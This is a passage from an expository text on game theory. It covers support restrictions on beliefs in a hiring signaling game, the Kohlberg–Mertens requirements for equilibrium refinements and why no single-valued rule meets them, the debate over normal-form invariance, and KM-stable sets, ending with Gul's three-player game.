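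Now suppose the receiver updates his belief as soon as he sees In, before he learns whether proof will follow. We can model this by giving him a move at that point that affects nobody's payoff, such as acknowledging the candidate's arrival. Since only Strong chooses In, he is then certain that he faces Strong. For the equilibrium to hold, he must drop this certainty if no proof arrives, and believe with probability at least 1/2 that he faces Weak. The support restriction forbids this, so he remains certain that he faces Strong and hires without proof. Weak can then choose In, offer no proof, and get 8 instead of 0.

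There is also no equilibrium in which Weak enters only some of the time. The receiver is then never certain after In, so the restriction does not bind. But Weak must be indifferent between In and Out, which requires *h* = 0.2. At that value Strong gets 3 without proof and 8 with it, so she always proves her ability. A sender without proof must then be Weak, so the receiver turns her away, and Weak no longer wants to enter. If Weak always enters, the cases in the table's first three rows apply and fail as before. These arguments use only Bayes' rule where it applies, so a looser definition of equilibrium with the same restriction would have no solution either.

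The failure comes from a jump in the receiver's behaviour. If Weak enters one time in a million, a missing proof reveals that she is Weak and the receiver does not hire, but if she never enters, the restriction makes him hire for certain. Arguments that an equilibrium exists rely on behaviour that is optimal along a sequence remaining optimal in the limit, and here it does not.

### Why the switch in belief is consistent

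Ordinary trembles can produce the receiver's seemingly abrupt change of mind. Suppose Weak chooses In by mistake with probability ε, and Strong forgets the proof with probability ε². If ε is 1%, the probability that the sender is Weak and chooses In is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, against 0.4 for Strong, so about 1.5% of those who choose In are Weak. The probability that the sender is Strong and forgets the proof is only 0.4 × 0.0001 = 0.00004, so more than 99% of those who choose In without proof are Weak. As ε goes to zero, the receiver becomes certain after In that the sender is Strong, and certain after seeing no proof that the sender is Weak. Both beliefs are limits of Bayes' rule calculations along the same sequence of trembles, as Kreps and Wilson's consistency requires.

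The result does not require Strong to be so careful. If both mistakes have probability ε, 60% of senders without proof are Weak, and the receiver still turns them away. He would want to hire only if Strong forgot her proof more than one and a half times as often as Weak entered by mistake. In that case, Weak can enter on purpose until she accounts for half of the senders without proof. The receiver is then willing to hire with probability 0.2, which makes Weak indifferent about entering, much as in the strong-signal component of the one-round game. The outcome that the support restriction eliminates therefore survives every pattern of small mistakes.

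*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (Milchtaich, 2023) describes a common requirement that a player's later beliefs follow from his earlier ones whenever possible. The switch satisfies this requirement. A receiver who is certain that the sender is Strong, and who expects Strong to supply proof, gives a missing proof probability zero. His earlier belief therefore does not determine what he should believe when the proof is missing, and the restriction stipulates that belief.

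### The published examples

In *Support restrictions and sequential equilibria*, Madrigal, Tan and Werlang (1987) considered equilibria in which the support of the belief at each information set lies within the supports at the information sets before it. They used an example to show why such equilibria often fail to exist, and found that the restriction can also exclude "very salient equilibria".

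Both problems appear in the hiring game. When the share of Strong senders rises from 0.4 to 0.6, equilibria that satisfy the restriction exist again. In one, both types choose In, nobody supplies proof, and the receiver hires everyone. In another, Strong supplies proof a third of the time and the receiver hires a sender without proof with probability 0.7. The receiver's average payoff is 0.2 in both. The separating outcome, in which Strong supplies proof and Weak stays out, gives him 0.6 and is still a sequential equilibrium outcome, but the restriction rules it out.

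Nöldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Switching Away From Probability One Beliefs*, reached a similar conclusion for a class of repeated signaling games. They called players whose beliefs satisfy the restriction "obstinate" and the assumption itself "rather dubious". They found that in general it produces too much pooling, meaning too many outcomes in which different types behave alike.

Van Damme works through one of their games. The sender is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2, and she chooses L or R. L ends the round, and after R the receiver answers *l* or *r*. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium has type 1 choosing L, type 2 choosing R and the receiver answering *r*. In the two-round version, the players stay the same and the sender keeps her type. Before the second round, the receiver learns only the sender's first-round choice, not either player's payoff.

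Type 1 chooses L in both rounds because L is always better for her. Type 2 chooses R in the last round because R is better for her there. In equilibrium, she cannot gain by choosing L in the first round to pass for type 1 and get the friendlier answer *l* later. Only type 2 would play L and then R, so the receiver would recognise her and answer *r*, and she would have done better with R in both rounds. Hence the only Nash equilibrium outcome is L twice for type 1 and R twice for type 2.

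To deter type 2 from imitating type 1 with L and then sending R, the receiver must be likely enough to answer that sequence with *r*. But L in the first round has made him certain that he faces type 1, and if he stays certain, his best answer to R is *l*. Requiring him to stay certain therefore conflicts with the game's only equilibrium outcome.

Van Damme considers the change of belief quite natural. After L, the receiver has no evidence that anyone has departed from the equilibrium, so he holds the equilibrium belief. After L and then R, he has such evidence, and he revises his belief because only type 2 could have had a reason to mislead him.

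In the hiring game, the receiver's inference is a little less clear because both types could gain by arriving without proof. Strong would save the cost of 3 if the receiver hired her anyway, but she gains only if he hires with probability above 0.7, while Weak gains at any probability above 0.2. Weak therefore gains whenever Strong does, so under universal divinity, one of the rules that Banks and colleagues tested, the receiver also attributes the missing proof to Weak.

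Nöldeke and van Damme add that equilibria violating the restriction may reflect reputation effects. In the hiring game, a candidate who chooses In briefly has a perfect reputation but loses it if she fails to supply the proof. If she could not lose it, Weak would also choose In to acquire it, and it would no longer be perfect.

### What defenders can reply

The argument that evidence never disappears is correct when the evidence is conclusive. Weak cannot supply proof, so a receiver who has seen it should never again doubt that the sender is Strong. Sequential equilibrium already guarantees this, because no tremble can make Weak do something she is unable to do. But Weak is able to choose In. The receiver rules her out after In only because he predicts that it would not be worthwhile for her. That prediction assumes that everyone is following the equilibrium, and a missing proof shows that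 someone is not.

Defenders could adopt a weaker principle from Battigalli and Bonanno (1997), under which a person who considers a state impossible must continue to do so unless new information excludes every state she previously thought possible. The principle's effect depends on what counts as a state. If a state is just the sender's type, a missing proof does not exclude Strong, who could have skipped it, so the receiver must keep believing the sender is Strong. If a state also describes what the sender does, the only state the receiver still thinks possible after In is "Strong, and about to supply proof". The missing proof excludes that state, so the receiver may believe the sender is Weak. The second definition is better here because the receiver was certain about the sender's behaviour as well as her type.

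A stronger reply is that some discipline on beliefs is necessary. Milchtaich observes that analysts often choose off-path beliefs much as they choose strategies, with little to justify them. If a receiver may abandon any conviction after any surprise, an analyst can support strange outcomes by having him do so whenever convenient. The restriction prevents this, but it also prevents justified changes of mind. Rules based on which type stood to gain from the surprise allow these and limit changes made for the analyst's convenience, though they are harder to apply in a game with many rounds.

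Defenders of the restriction might also settle for approximate equilibrium. Suppose Weak chooses In with probability one in a million. The receiver is then never certain after In that the sender is Strong, so the restriction does not bind, and he turns away anyone without proof. Weak's average payoff is two millionths lower than if Weak always stayed out, and nobody else can gain by changing strategy. This restores a solution, but its outcome is almost exactly the one the restriction was supposed to exclude.

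The most constructive defence of the rule is to look for informative equilibria that obey it. *Only Time Will Tell* does so under the assumption that every type wants the receiver to take her for a higher one. Separation then has to happen by attrition. The weakest type randomizes between revealing herself and imitating the stronger types, so the receiver's doubts shrink gradually. The hiring game works this way if Strong cannot prove her ability. Weak enters two times in three, the receiver hires one entrant in five, and Weak is indifferent between entering and staying out. Strong gets 3 here. Once she can get 8 by proving her ability, she stops pooling with Weak, and no equilibrium obeys the rule.

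## Why no single equilibrium can meet the axioms

Some games have no equilibrium that obeys the support restriction, even though the restriction looks sensible on its own. In 1986 Kohlberg and Mertens listed the properties a good solution ought to have and asked whether any solution could have them all. Govindan and Wilson recall that Kohlberg and Mertens did not "feel ready" to call these properties axioms, but later authors have treated them as axioms. Two small games are enough to prove that no rule that picks a single equilibrium can satisfy the whole list.

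### The six requirements

- Existence: every game has at least one solution.
- Connectedness: every solution is a connected set of equilibria. A single equilibrium counts as one.
- Backward induction: a solution of a game tree contains a backward induction equilibrium of that tree, for example a sequential one.
- Invariance: games with the same reduced normal form have the same solutions.
- Admissibility: no equilibrium in a solution uses a weakly dominated strategy.
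- Iterated dominance: if the analyst deletes a weakly dominated strategy, the solution of the original game contains a solution of the smaller game.

Existence matters because game theorists usually argue by elimination. Van Damme points out that when necessary conditions leave only one candidate, the analyst can call it the solution only if he knows that every game has one. Otherwise the conditions may contradict each other. Connectedness limits a solution to one pattern of behavior. Without it, a solution of the entry-signaling game could combine the strong-signal and weak-signal components, and so would not predict which signal people send.

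Backward induction must be listed separately because dominance does not always imply it, as in the game with a sure payoff of 5. Authors differ on which formal concept should represent it. Kohlberg and Mertens used sequential equilibrium, van Damme requires a proper equilibrium, and Govindan and Wilson require a quasi-perfect one.

Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium would be a poor choice, because it can conflict with admissibility. Hillas and Kohlberg retell an example by Mertens in which two people agree on what should be done and vote on who should do it. If each votes for the other, the right thing happens automatically, and if each votes for himself, a coin toss decides who does it. Whoever does it may do the wrong thing by mistake, which feels slightly worse to him than to the other player. A player who trusts himself to choose correctly should vote for himself, since that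 leaves less room for the other's mistakes. In every perfect equilibrium, however, at least one player certainly votes for the other, because he takes his own possible mistakes into account, is at least as likely to make one as the other player, and would rather not be the one who causes a wrong result. Quasi-perfect equilibrium avoids this conflict.

The case for invariance is that a rational player should not care how someone describes his options. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often respond differently to the same information when its presentation changes. Govindan and Wilson argue that a theory of rational play should be free of such framing effects.

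Admissibility comes from the theory of individual decisions. A weakly dominated strategy does as well as the strategy that dominates it only if the player is certain that the others will avoid particular moves. Iterated dominance extends this reasoning to what players know about each other. If everybody knows that nobody uses a dominated strategy, its presence in the game should not matter.

### The same choice in one step or two

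Kohlberg and Mertens showed with a three-choice game that sequential equilibrium fails invariance. Player 1 chooses T, which ends the game, or M or B. After M or B, player 2 chooses L or R without knowing which of the two player 1 chose. The number *x* lies between 1 and 2.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| M | 3, 3 | *x*, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that player 1 makes a single choice among T, M and B. Then, in one sequential equilibrium, she takes T because player 2 would answer R. If player 2 thinks she chose B with probability β, L gives him 3(1 − β) and R gives him β, so R is optimal when β is at least 3/4. Consistency allows that belief because player 1 may slip to B more than three times as often as to M.

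Her choice can also be split into two steps. She first decides whether to take T, and if she doesn't, she chooses between M and B. The second step begins a subgame in which M gives her more than B whatever player 2 does (3 rather than 0 if he answers L, and *x* rather than 1 if he answers R). She therefore chooses M, he answers L, and she gets 3 by not taking T, so T is no longer part of any sequential equilibrium.

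Player 1 learns nothing between the two steps, player 2 sees nothing new, and every combination of plans leads to the same payoffs as before. The two trees have the same reduced normal form, shown in the table above, but only one of them allows T.

This contrast arises because *x* is between 1 and 2. M is better than B in every case because *x* is greater than 1, and T is attractive to a player who expects R because *x* is less than 2. If *x* were less than 1, the second step would have another equilibrium, in which the players choose B and R and player 1 gets only 1, and T would be sequential in both trees.

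Player 1 could also decide first whether to play M and then between T and B, or first whether to play B and then between T and M. T remains sequential in both of these trees. Player 1 never compares M directly with B in either one, so the analyst can still assume that player 1 plays B by mistake more often than M. What sequential equilibrium excludes therefore depends on which alternatives player 1 compares directly in the tree.

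F. B. Thompson and Norman Dalkey had studied such redrawings in the early 1950s. Thompson listed four changes that leave a game strategically the same: merging two consecutive moves by one player, as in the three-choice game; swapping the order of two moves when neither mover sees the other's choice; adding or removing a move that affects nothing; and adding or removing a distinction between positions that a player's own earlier choice already keeps apart. These changes can turn any tree into any other that has the same table once duplicate strategies are removed. Kohlberg and Mertens also treated a strategy as redundant if it is equivalent to a lottery over existing strategies.

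Proper equilibrium does not depend on how the analyst groups the choices, since it yields sequential play in every tree with the same normal form. Van Damme, and Kohlberg and Mertens, proved this. If action *c* is optimal at an information set and action *c*′ is not, given the other players' trembles, then for every plan that prescribes *c*′ there, some other plan prescribes *c* and does strictly better. Properness makes each inferior plan vanishingly rare compared with a better one, so the plans that use *c*′ together become negligible next to those that use *c*. In the limit, the player chooses only optimal actions at every information set, including those that nobody expects to reach. In the three-choice game, B becomes negligible next to M, so player 2 answers L and T fails in every version of the tree.

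There is a partial converse. Hillas and Kohlberg state that a sequence of trembles supports an equilibrium as proper exactly when the same sequence makes it quasi-perfect in every tree with that normal form. The sequence must be the same for every tree, because John Hillas found an equilibrium that is not proper but is quasi-perfect in every such tree when the trembles can differ between trees.

The theorem applies only to trees that share a full normal form, with exactly the same pure strategies. If two trees share only a reduced normal form, one may include a lottery as a separate pure strategy, while in the other the player must randomize between her other strategies to produce it. Properness ranks mistakes by how much they reduce the player's payoff, and the extra strategy adds another mistake to the ranking.

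### A lottery that ought to change nothing

Kohlberg and Mertens used a zero-sum matching game with an outside option to derive an impossibility result from this gap. Player 1 can choose T for a certain payoff of 1, or she can choose M or B. If she chooses M or B, player 2 chooses L or R without seeing which she chose. He wins if he answers M with R or B with L.

| Player 1's winnings | L | R |
|---|---|---|
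| T | 1 | 1 |
| M | 2 | -2 |
| B | -2 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability that player 2 chooses L. M gives player 1 an expected payoff of 4*q* − 2, and B gives her 2 − 4*q*. Neither is better than T if *q* is between 1/4 and 3/4. In every Nash equilibrium, she takes T and *q* is in that range. If she first decides in the game tree whether to take T, and then chooses between M and B, the second stage is an ordinary matching game. Both players randomize evenly in that stage, so backward induction requires *q* = 1/2.

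We can add a fourth strategy, Y, to player 1's second stage. Y is a lottery that gives her the payoff of T with probability *a* and otherwise plays M, where 0 < *a* < 1. Player 2 moves only if the lottery leads to M, and he cannot tell whether she chose M directly. The lottery gives her nothing new, because she could already randomize between T and M. Deleting it leaves the table above, so the games for all values of *a* have the same reduced normal form.

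To find the backward induction solution, look at the second stage alone. Y pays player 1

*a* + (1 − *a*)(4*q* − 2).

First, *q* must be less than 3/4. If it were 3/4 or more, M and Y would each give player 1 at least 1, and B would give at most −1. Player 1 would then choose only M or Y, and player 2 would answer R for certain, making *q* equal to 0, a contradiction. Since *q* is below 3/4, M is worth less than 1. Y mixes M with a sure 1 and is therefore better than M, so player 1 never uses M in the second stage.

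That leaves Y and B. If she strictly preferred Y, player 2 would always answer R, and B would then be the better choice. If she strictly preferred B, he would always answer L, and Y would be better. She must therefore be indifferent:

2 − 4*q* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(4*q* − 2).

Collecting the terms in *q* gives 4 − 3*a* = 4*q*(2 − *a*), so

*q* = (4 − 3*a*)/(8 − 4*a*).

Player 1 plays Y with probability 1/(2 − *a*), which makes player 2 indifferent as well. The second stage is worth *a*/(2 − *a*) to her, which is always less than 1, so she still takes T.

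| Weight *a* on T in the lottery | Probability of L that backward induction requires | Value of the second stage to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Y is a copy of M) | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.464 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.350 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.295 | 0.82 |

A rule that satisfies invariance must give the same answer for every row, since the lottery is redundant. If the rule picks a single equilibrium, it must therefore give the same value of *q* in every row. But only one value of *q* in each row is consistent with backward induction, and that value is different in each row. No single-valued rule can therefore satisfy both requirements. The argument does not use admissibility or iterated dominance.

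The same calculation shows why properness no longer selects *q* = 1/2. At that value, M and B lose player 1 the same amount, so they can be equally frequent mistakes and player 2 is willing to randomize evenly. The lottery loses her less than either, because it sometimes gives her the sure 1. Properness therefore requires it to be far more frequent than B. When player 2 gets to move, he will then almost always face M and will want to answer R. He no longer randomizes evenly, and the proper equilibrium moves to the new value of *q*.

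A set of equilibria can avoid the contradiction, but only if it is large. As *a* runs from 0 to 1, the required *q* moves from 1/2 down towards 1/4, and by symmetry a lottery between T and B moves it up towards 3/4. A closed solution that satisfies invariance and contains the backward induction equilibrium of each tree must therefore include every *q* from 1/4 to 3/4, which is the whole component of equilibria. Van Damme traces out a component in the same way for a similar game. The KM-stable set of the matching game fails this test because it contains only the two end points, 1/4 and 3/4.

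In the matching game, having a large set of equilibria does little harm. Player 1 takes T in every member of the set, so the outcome is always the same, and the members differ only in what player 2 would do after a move that player 1 never makes. In the three-choice game, however, whether T can be the outcome at all depends on how the tree is drawn. Replacing single equilibria with sets, while keeping sequential equilibrium for each tree, would therefore solve only the matching game's problem.

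### Deleting strategies in a different order

The second impossibility needs no tree. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 plays T because it gives her more than M or B whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then gets 2 from either L or R. Deleting B, which T strictly dominates, leaves a game in which L is as good as R against T and better against M. R is therefore weakly dominated, and admissibility leaves only the equilibrium (T, L). Deleting M instead leaves only (T, R), by the same reasoning. Iterated dominance requires that neither deletion change the solution, so a single solution of the original game would have to be both (T, L) and (T, R).

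Hillas and Kohlberg think this happens because the two requirements have somewhat inconsistent motives. Under admissibility, strategies that nobody will play still matter because they break ties, so player 2 should prefer L because M is still a remote possibility. Iterated dominance lets the analyst discard some of these unplayed strategies as irrelevant, and here the discarded strategies are the ones that break the tie.

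A set-valued solution again avoids the problem. In the original game, both columns are admissible for player 2, since L is better against M and R is better against B. The solution can consist of T with every mixture of L and R, which contains the solutions of both smaller games. This is why the iterated dominance requirement says only that a game's solution must contain a solution of the smaller game. Kohlberg and Mertens considered the opposite requirement, that adding a dominated strategy should leave the solutions unchanged, and dropped it. Govindan and Wilson explain why with the top row of the table. If T is player 1's only strategy, every choice by player 2 is reasonable. Adding one strictly dominated row leaves only L admissible, and adding a different one leaves only R. Even set-valued solutions therefore cannot satisfy admissibility and also stay exactly the same when dominated strategies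 are added.

Govindan and Wilson see two ways to respond, which are to give up admissibility or to narrow the class of additions that count as irrelevant. They prefer the second because they regard admissibility as fundamental. Suppose the new row gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in both columns, and gives player 2 *a* against L and *b* against R. If *a* and *b* are equal, player 2 has no more reason to favor one column after the new row than after T. To him the new row is a copy of T, so the two games should have the same solutions. If *a* and *b* differ, the row gives him a new reason to prefer one column, so the addition no longer counts as irrelevant, even though player 1 will never use it. In general, they require a map that translates every strategy in the larger game into a mixture of strategies in the original one. For play close to the original strategies, each player must rank his original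 options the same way before and after translation.

The two impossibility results leave a choice between weakening the requirements and giving up single equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg concede that weakening the requirements may seem more natural. One could settle for Nash equilibrium, or for perfect equilibrium of the normal form, and accept that the requirements conflict. Hillas and Kohlberg choose sets instead, arguing that a player who stays out needs no precise forecast. They admit that this reasoning becomes harder with more players. For example, the matching game could have a third player who gains by guessing whether player 2 would play L or R, and whose guess affects nobody else. This player needs a forecast of player 2, and the best guess varies within the set. They say they see no way to formalize their interpretation in such cases.

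### Does the table lose information?

The conflict between backward induction and invariance disappears if invariance is wrong, as Selten thought it was. Hillas and Kohlberg report his view that reducing a tree to its table loses information. On this view, the game with a sure payoff of 5 and its table are different games, so taking the 5 is unreasonable in the tree but may be reasonable if both players choose complete plans at the same time. Kreps and Wilson took the same side in 1982, arguing that normal-form analysis ignores what players expect to happen off the equilibrium path.

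Kohlberg and Mertens replied that the table does capture these expectations. A player who has to submit a full plan in advance can think through every contingency she would face during the game, and each consideration affects her incentives just as it would during play. If deviating at some later information set would benefit her, she can write that deviation into her plan. The theorem about proper equilibrium supports this, because it recovers sequential play from the table alone. Van Damme adds that George Mailath, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels showed in 1993 how to recover subgames and subgame perfect equilibria from the table as well.

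*Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, shows that it may be impossible to reconstruct a game's tree from its reduced normal form. This result alone does not support Selten's side, because Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger accept that the reduced normal form contains all the strategically relevant information. The dispute is about whether any of the missing information should affect rational play.

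In Selten's theory, player 2 has good reason to answer differently in the two trees. People make mistakes at every point where they have to move, and the trees differ in how many such points there are. If player 1 chooses among T, M and B in one step, she may choose B by mistake as easily as M. If she chooses in two steps and mistakenly passes over T, she gets to think again and will choose M. Aumann also thought the theory needed mistakes. He argued in 1987 that a strong form of rationality must leave players slightly suspicious that the others are irrational.

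Hillas and Kohlberg disagree. They suggest that if mistakes are real, the analyst should write them into the game as chance moves with stated probabilities. The one-step and two-step versions then have different tables, so invariance no longer requires the same solution for both. This seems the better approach, because it makes the analyst state any assumptions about mistakes. Without such assumptions, there is no reason to treat the two trees differently. The drawback is that the analyst has to know how people err, which a theory of vanishing trembles was meant to make unnecessary.

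Invariance is also a narrower requirement than critics sometimes suppose. Hillas and Kohlberg apply it only to whether a pattern of play is self-enforcing, meaning that nobody who expects it has a reason to depart from it. They do not claim that people will behave the same way in equivalent games. They illustrate the difference with Mertens's stronger form of invariance, under which only the players' best replies matter. The second game below is the first with 7 subtracted from player 1's payoffs when player 2 chooses L, and from player 2's payoffs when player 1 chooses T.

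| | First game, L | First game, R | Second game, L | Second game, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 9, 9 | 0, 7 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| B | 7, 0 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

The subtraction cannot change anyone's best reply, because each player loses the same amount whatever he or she does. Yet (T, L) is the most profitable outcome in the first game and a poor one in the second, and few people would expect the same play in both. The stronger form of invariance requires only that (T, L) and (B, R) each be self-enforcing in both games, so an experiment in which people played the two games differently would not refute it.

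Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022) raise a more serious objection in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*. They accept that two trees with the same table present a player with the same decision problem if her beliefs about the others are fixed. But players who learn the game by playing it form their beliefs from what they observe, which depends on the tree. The paper's model resembles the one Fudenberg and He used for signaling games. An outcome is patiently stable if it can persist as the players become very patient and very long-lived.

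The learning model is consistent with Kohlberg and Mertens's view of the three-choice game. Clark and colleagues prove that merging two consecutive moves by the same player never changes the set of patiently stable outcomes, because it doesn't change what anyone observes. They illustrate this with two trees of the same kind. Staying out is a sequential equilibrium outcome in only one of them, but the learning model treats them alike. Of the three approaches, only sequential equilibrium distinguishes between the trees.

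Replacing the whole tree with its table, however, can change which outcomes are patiently stable. In another of their examples, three players move in turn, and each can either drop, which ends the game, or pass. Under backward induction, all three pass. The tree also has a patiently stable outcome in which the first two players would drop and the third would pass. The second player gets to move so rarely that it is not worth her while to try passing, so she never learns what the third player would do. In the table, the three choose their strategies simultaneously and see one another's choices afterwards. The second player therefore observes the third player's strategy in every round, whatever she plays herself. She learns that he passes and starts to pass too. The first player then learns that she passes, and the only patiently stable outcome is the one in which everybody passes.

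In this example, backward induction holds in the table but not in the tree, although Selten worried that moving to the table would weaken it. Clark and colleagues conclude that learning outcomes should be the same only for games that give players both the same best replies and the same feedback. Matching the feedback doesn't require the full tree. It is enough to add to the table a record of what each player sees at the end of a round, for instance that nobody learns the later players' plans if the first player drops. The outcome in which the first two players drop is then patiently stable again.

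## Robust sets that contain no backward induction equilibrium

Kohlberg and Mertens therefore looked for a set-valued solution that depends only on the payoff table. Their best candidate, the KM-stable set, meets most of their requirements. But it can leave out every backward induction equilibrium, and in one game it allows an outcome that backward induction excludes.

### The definition

De Stefano Grigis (2015), in *Essays on Nash Equilibrium Refinements*, restates the 1986 definition. Each player *i* has a small error rate δᵢ and a mixed strategy σᵢ that gives every pure strategy some positive probability. When player *i* intends to play *s*, the strategy he actually plays is

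(1 − δᵢ)*s* + δᵢσᵢ.

He therefore plays each of his strategies with at least a certain minimum probability, which he can exceed but not reduce. A set *Q* is KM-stable if it meets three conditions:

- *Q* is a closed set of Nash equilibria.
- For every distance ε > 0 there is a δ₀ > 0 such that, for all σᵢ and all error rates between 0 and δ₀, the perturbed game has an equilibrium within ε of some member of *Q*.
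- No smaller closed set meets the first two conditions.

Trembling-hand perfection requires an equilibrium to survive at least one sequence of trembles. The set *Q* must survive every sequence, but different members may survive different ones. In 1981 Akira Okada proposed the stricter requirement that a single equilibrium survive them all. Dilmé (2024, *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*) notes that many games of interest have no such equilibrium, even when their payoffs are generic.

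In the entry-signaling game, the KM-stable set in the strong-signal component needs two members because different trembles require different responses to a weak signal. The Entrant has to fight with probability 1 if Weak sends that signal by mistake more than nine times as often as Strong, and with probability 1/2 if Weak does so less than nine times as often.

Without the third condition, the set of all Nash equilibria would always qualify. Every perturbed game has an equilibrium, and as the trembles vanish, those equilibria can converge only to Nash equilibria of the original game.

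### What the definition guarantees

That argument also shows that a KM-stable set exists, because one can shrink the set of all Nash equilibria to a minimal robust set. Kohlberg and Mertens also proved that at least one KM-stable set lies inside a single component of the set of Nash equilibria. A generic game therefore has a KM-stable set whose equilibria all lead to the same outcome.

Admissibility holds because players in a perturbed game use all their strategies with positive probability. A weakly dominated strategy then does strictly worse than the strategy that dominates it, so nobody plays it with more than the minimum probability, which goes to zero.

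Invariance holds because choosing a lottery by mistake is equivalent to choosing the strategies it mixes by mistake. The lottery Y gives player 1 the sure payoff of T with probability *a* and otherwise plays M. If *a* is 0.4, choosing Y by mistake 1% of the time has the same effect as choosing T by mistake 0.4% of the time and M 0.6% of the time. Adding Y to the table therefore introduces no new kind of tremble.

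KM-stable sets satisfy iterated dominance because, after a weakly dominated strategy is deleted, part of the original set survives every tremble in the smaller game. Any such tremble can be extended to the larger game by giving the deleted strategy a probability far below that of any other mistake. The perturbed larger game has an equilibrium near the KM-stable set in which the dominated strategy is played only by mistake. As the probability of that mistake goes to zero, the equilibrium converges to an equilibrium of the perturbed smaller game. The same argument works for a strategy that is not a best reply to any member of the set, even if nothing dominates it.

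Connectedness and backward induction can both fail. Hillas and Kohlberg report that Kohlberg and Mertens knew of such shortcomings and regarded their definition as a first attempt.

The definition is also hard to use. Dilmé observes that economists rarely select equilibria with it, because a typical game tree has many candidate sets. Ruling out all but one is usually infeasible. Confirming a candidate directly requires checking every tremble and showing that no smaller set would do. Looking for a single stable outcome is easier when payoffs are generic, but common modelling assumptions, such as a constant discount factor or signals that don't affect payoffs, make them nongeneric.

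### Two points that survive every tremble

In the matching game from the impossibility proof, T gives player 1 a sure payoff of 1. M and B give her 2 or −2, depending on whether player 2 guesses which of them she chose. She takes T in every Nash equilibrium, and player 2 would answer L with probability *q* between 1/4 and 3/4.

Suppose she plays M by mistake 2% of the time and B by mistake 1% of the time. If she makes no adjustment, player 2 will find M more likely than B and answer R. But then B gives her almost 2, so she wants to play it. She can't play B all the time either, since he would then answer L. In equilibrium, she raises B to 2%, which makes player 2 willing to randomize. She is willing to do this only if B gives her exactly what T does:

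2 − 4*q* = 1, so *q* = 1/4.

If B is the more common mistake, she raises M instead, and 4*q* − 2 = 1 gives *q* = 3/4.

| Mistakes | Player 1's play in equilibrium | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|
| M 2%, B 1% | T 96%, M 2%, B 2% | 1/4 |
| M 1%, B 1% | T 98%, M 1%, B 1% | Any value from 1/4 to 3/4 |
| M 1%, B 2% | T 96%, M 2%, B 2% | 3/4 |

In each of the three cases, at least one of the values 1/4 and 3/4 works. Each is the only value that works for some trembles, so together they form a KM-stable set. The values in between, including 1/2, fail whenever the mistakes are unequal, because at those values player 1 strictly prefers T to both M and B and has no reason to correct the imbalance.

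In the tree where player 1 first decides whether to take T, however, backward induction requires *q* = 1/2. If *q* were 1/4, a player 1 who had not taken T would get 1 from B and −1 from M, so she would choose B. Player 2 would then always answer L, which contradicts *q* = 1/4. The KM-stable set therefore contains no sequential equilibrium of this tree. It is also not connected.

Player 1 takes T at both points, as she does in the sequential equilibrium, so the failure doesn't change the predicted outcome. The failure also depends on the third condition, that the set be minimal. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, keep the test against all trembles but do not require minimality. The whole interval from 1/4 to 3/4 then qualifies, and it contains the sequential equilibrium.

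Mathijs Jansen, Peter Jurg and Peter Borm proved in 1994 that Kohlberg and Mertens's minimal sets, the KM-stable sets, are always finite in two-player games. Such a set therefore cannot contain an interval like the one that invariance and backward induction require here, and it is connected only if it has a single member.

With three players, a KM-stable set can be infinite. *On the Finiteness of Stable Sets* (Hillas, Vermeulen and Jansen, 1996) gives an example in which player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 gets 1 from top and left or from bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. Player 3 has one sensible strategy and two strictly dominated ones, and player 2 can gain only if player 3 slips and plays a dominated one. One slip, with probability *e*, rewards player 2 for choosing left against bottom. The other, with probability *f*, rewards him for choosing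 right against top. Player 2 is indifferent when player 1 chooses top with probability *e*/(*e* + *f*), which can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on the tremble. The only KM-stable set of the game therefore contains a line of equilibria, in all of which player 2 mixes evenly. It also contains two separate pure-strategy equilibria, which are needed when one of player 3's slips is far rarer than the other, so the set is not connected.

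### Gul's game

Kohlberg and Mertens credit Faruk Gul with a three-player game in which the failure changes the outcome. Player 1 can stay out, which gives the three players (2, 0, 0), or she can enter. If she enters, all three choose *a* or *b* at the same time. With player 1's payoff first:

| | Players 2 and 3 both choose *a* | Both choose *b* | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses *a* | 0, 3, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 5, 1, 1 |
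| Player 1 chooses *b* | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 5, 1, 1 |

Players 2 and 3 want all three choices to match. Player 1 wants the other two to disagree, and if they agree she wants to choose differently from them.

To find the sequential equilibrium, let *p* be the probability that player 1 chooses *a* after entering, and *d* the probability that player 3 does. Player 2 gets 3*pd* + (1 − *d*) from *a* and *d* + 3(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) from *b*. The difference simplifies to

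*d* + 3*p* − 2,

so he prefers *a* when this is positive. Player 3 reasons in the same way about player 2.

If players 2 and 3 were both certain to choose *a*, player 1 would choose *b*, and they would want to switch. The same argument rules out both being certain to choose *b*. They do settle on one of these if *p* is above 2/3 or below 1/3, so *p* must lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and both must randomize, choosing *a* with probability 2 − 3*p*. Player 1 must also be indifferent, which requires this probability to be 1/2, so *p* is 1/2 as well. Players 2 and 3 then choose differently half the time, and player 1 gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.75 from entering, which is more than the 2 she gets from staying out. In the only sequential equilibrium, she therefore enters and everyone randomizes evenly, with payoffs (2.75, 1.25, 1.25).

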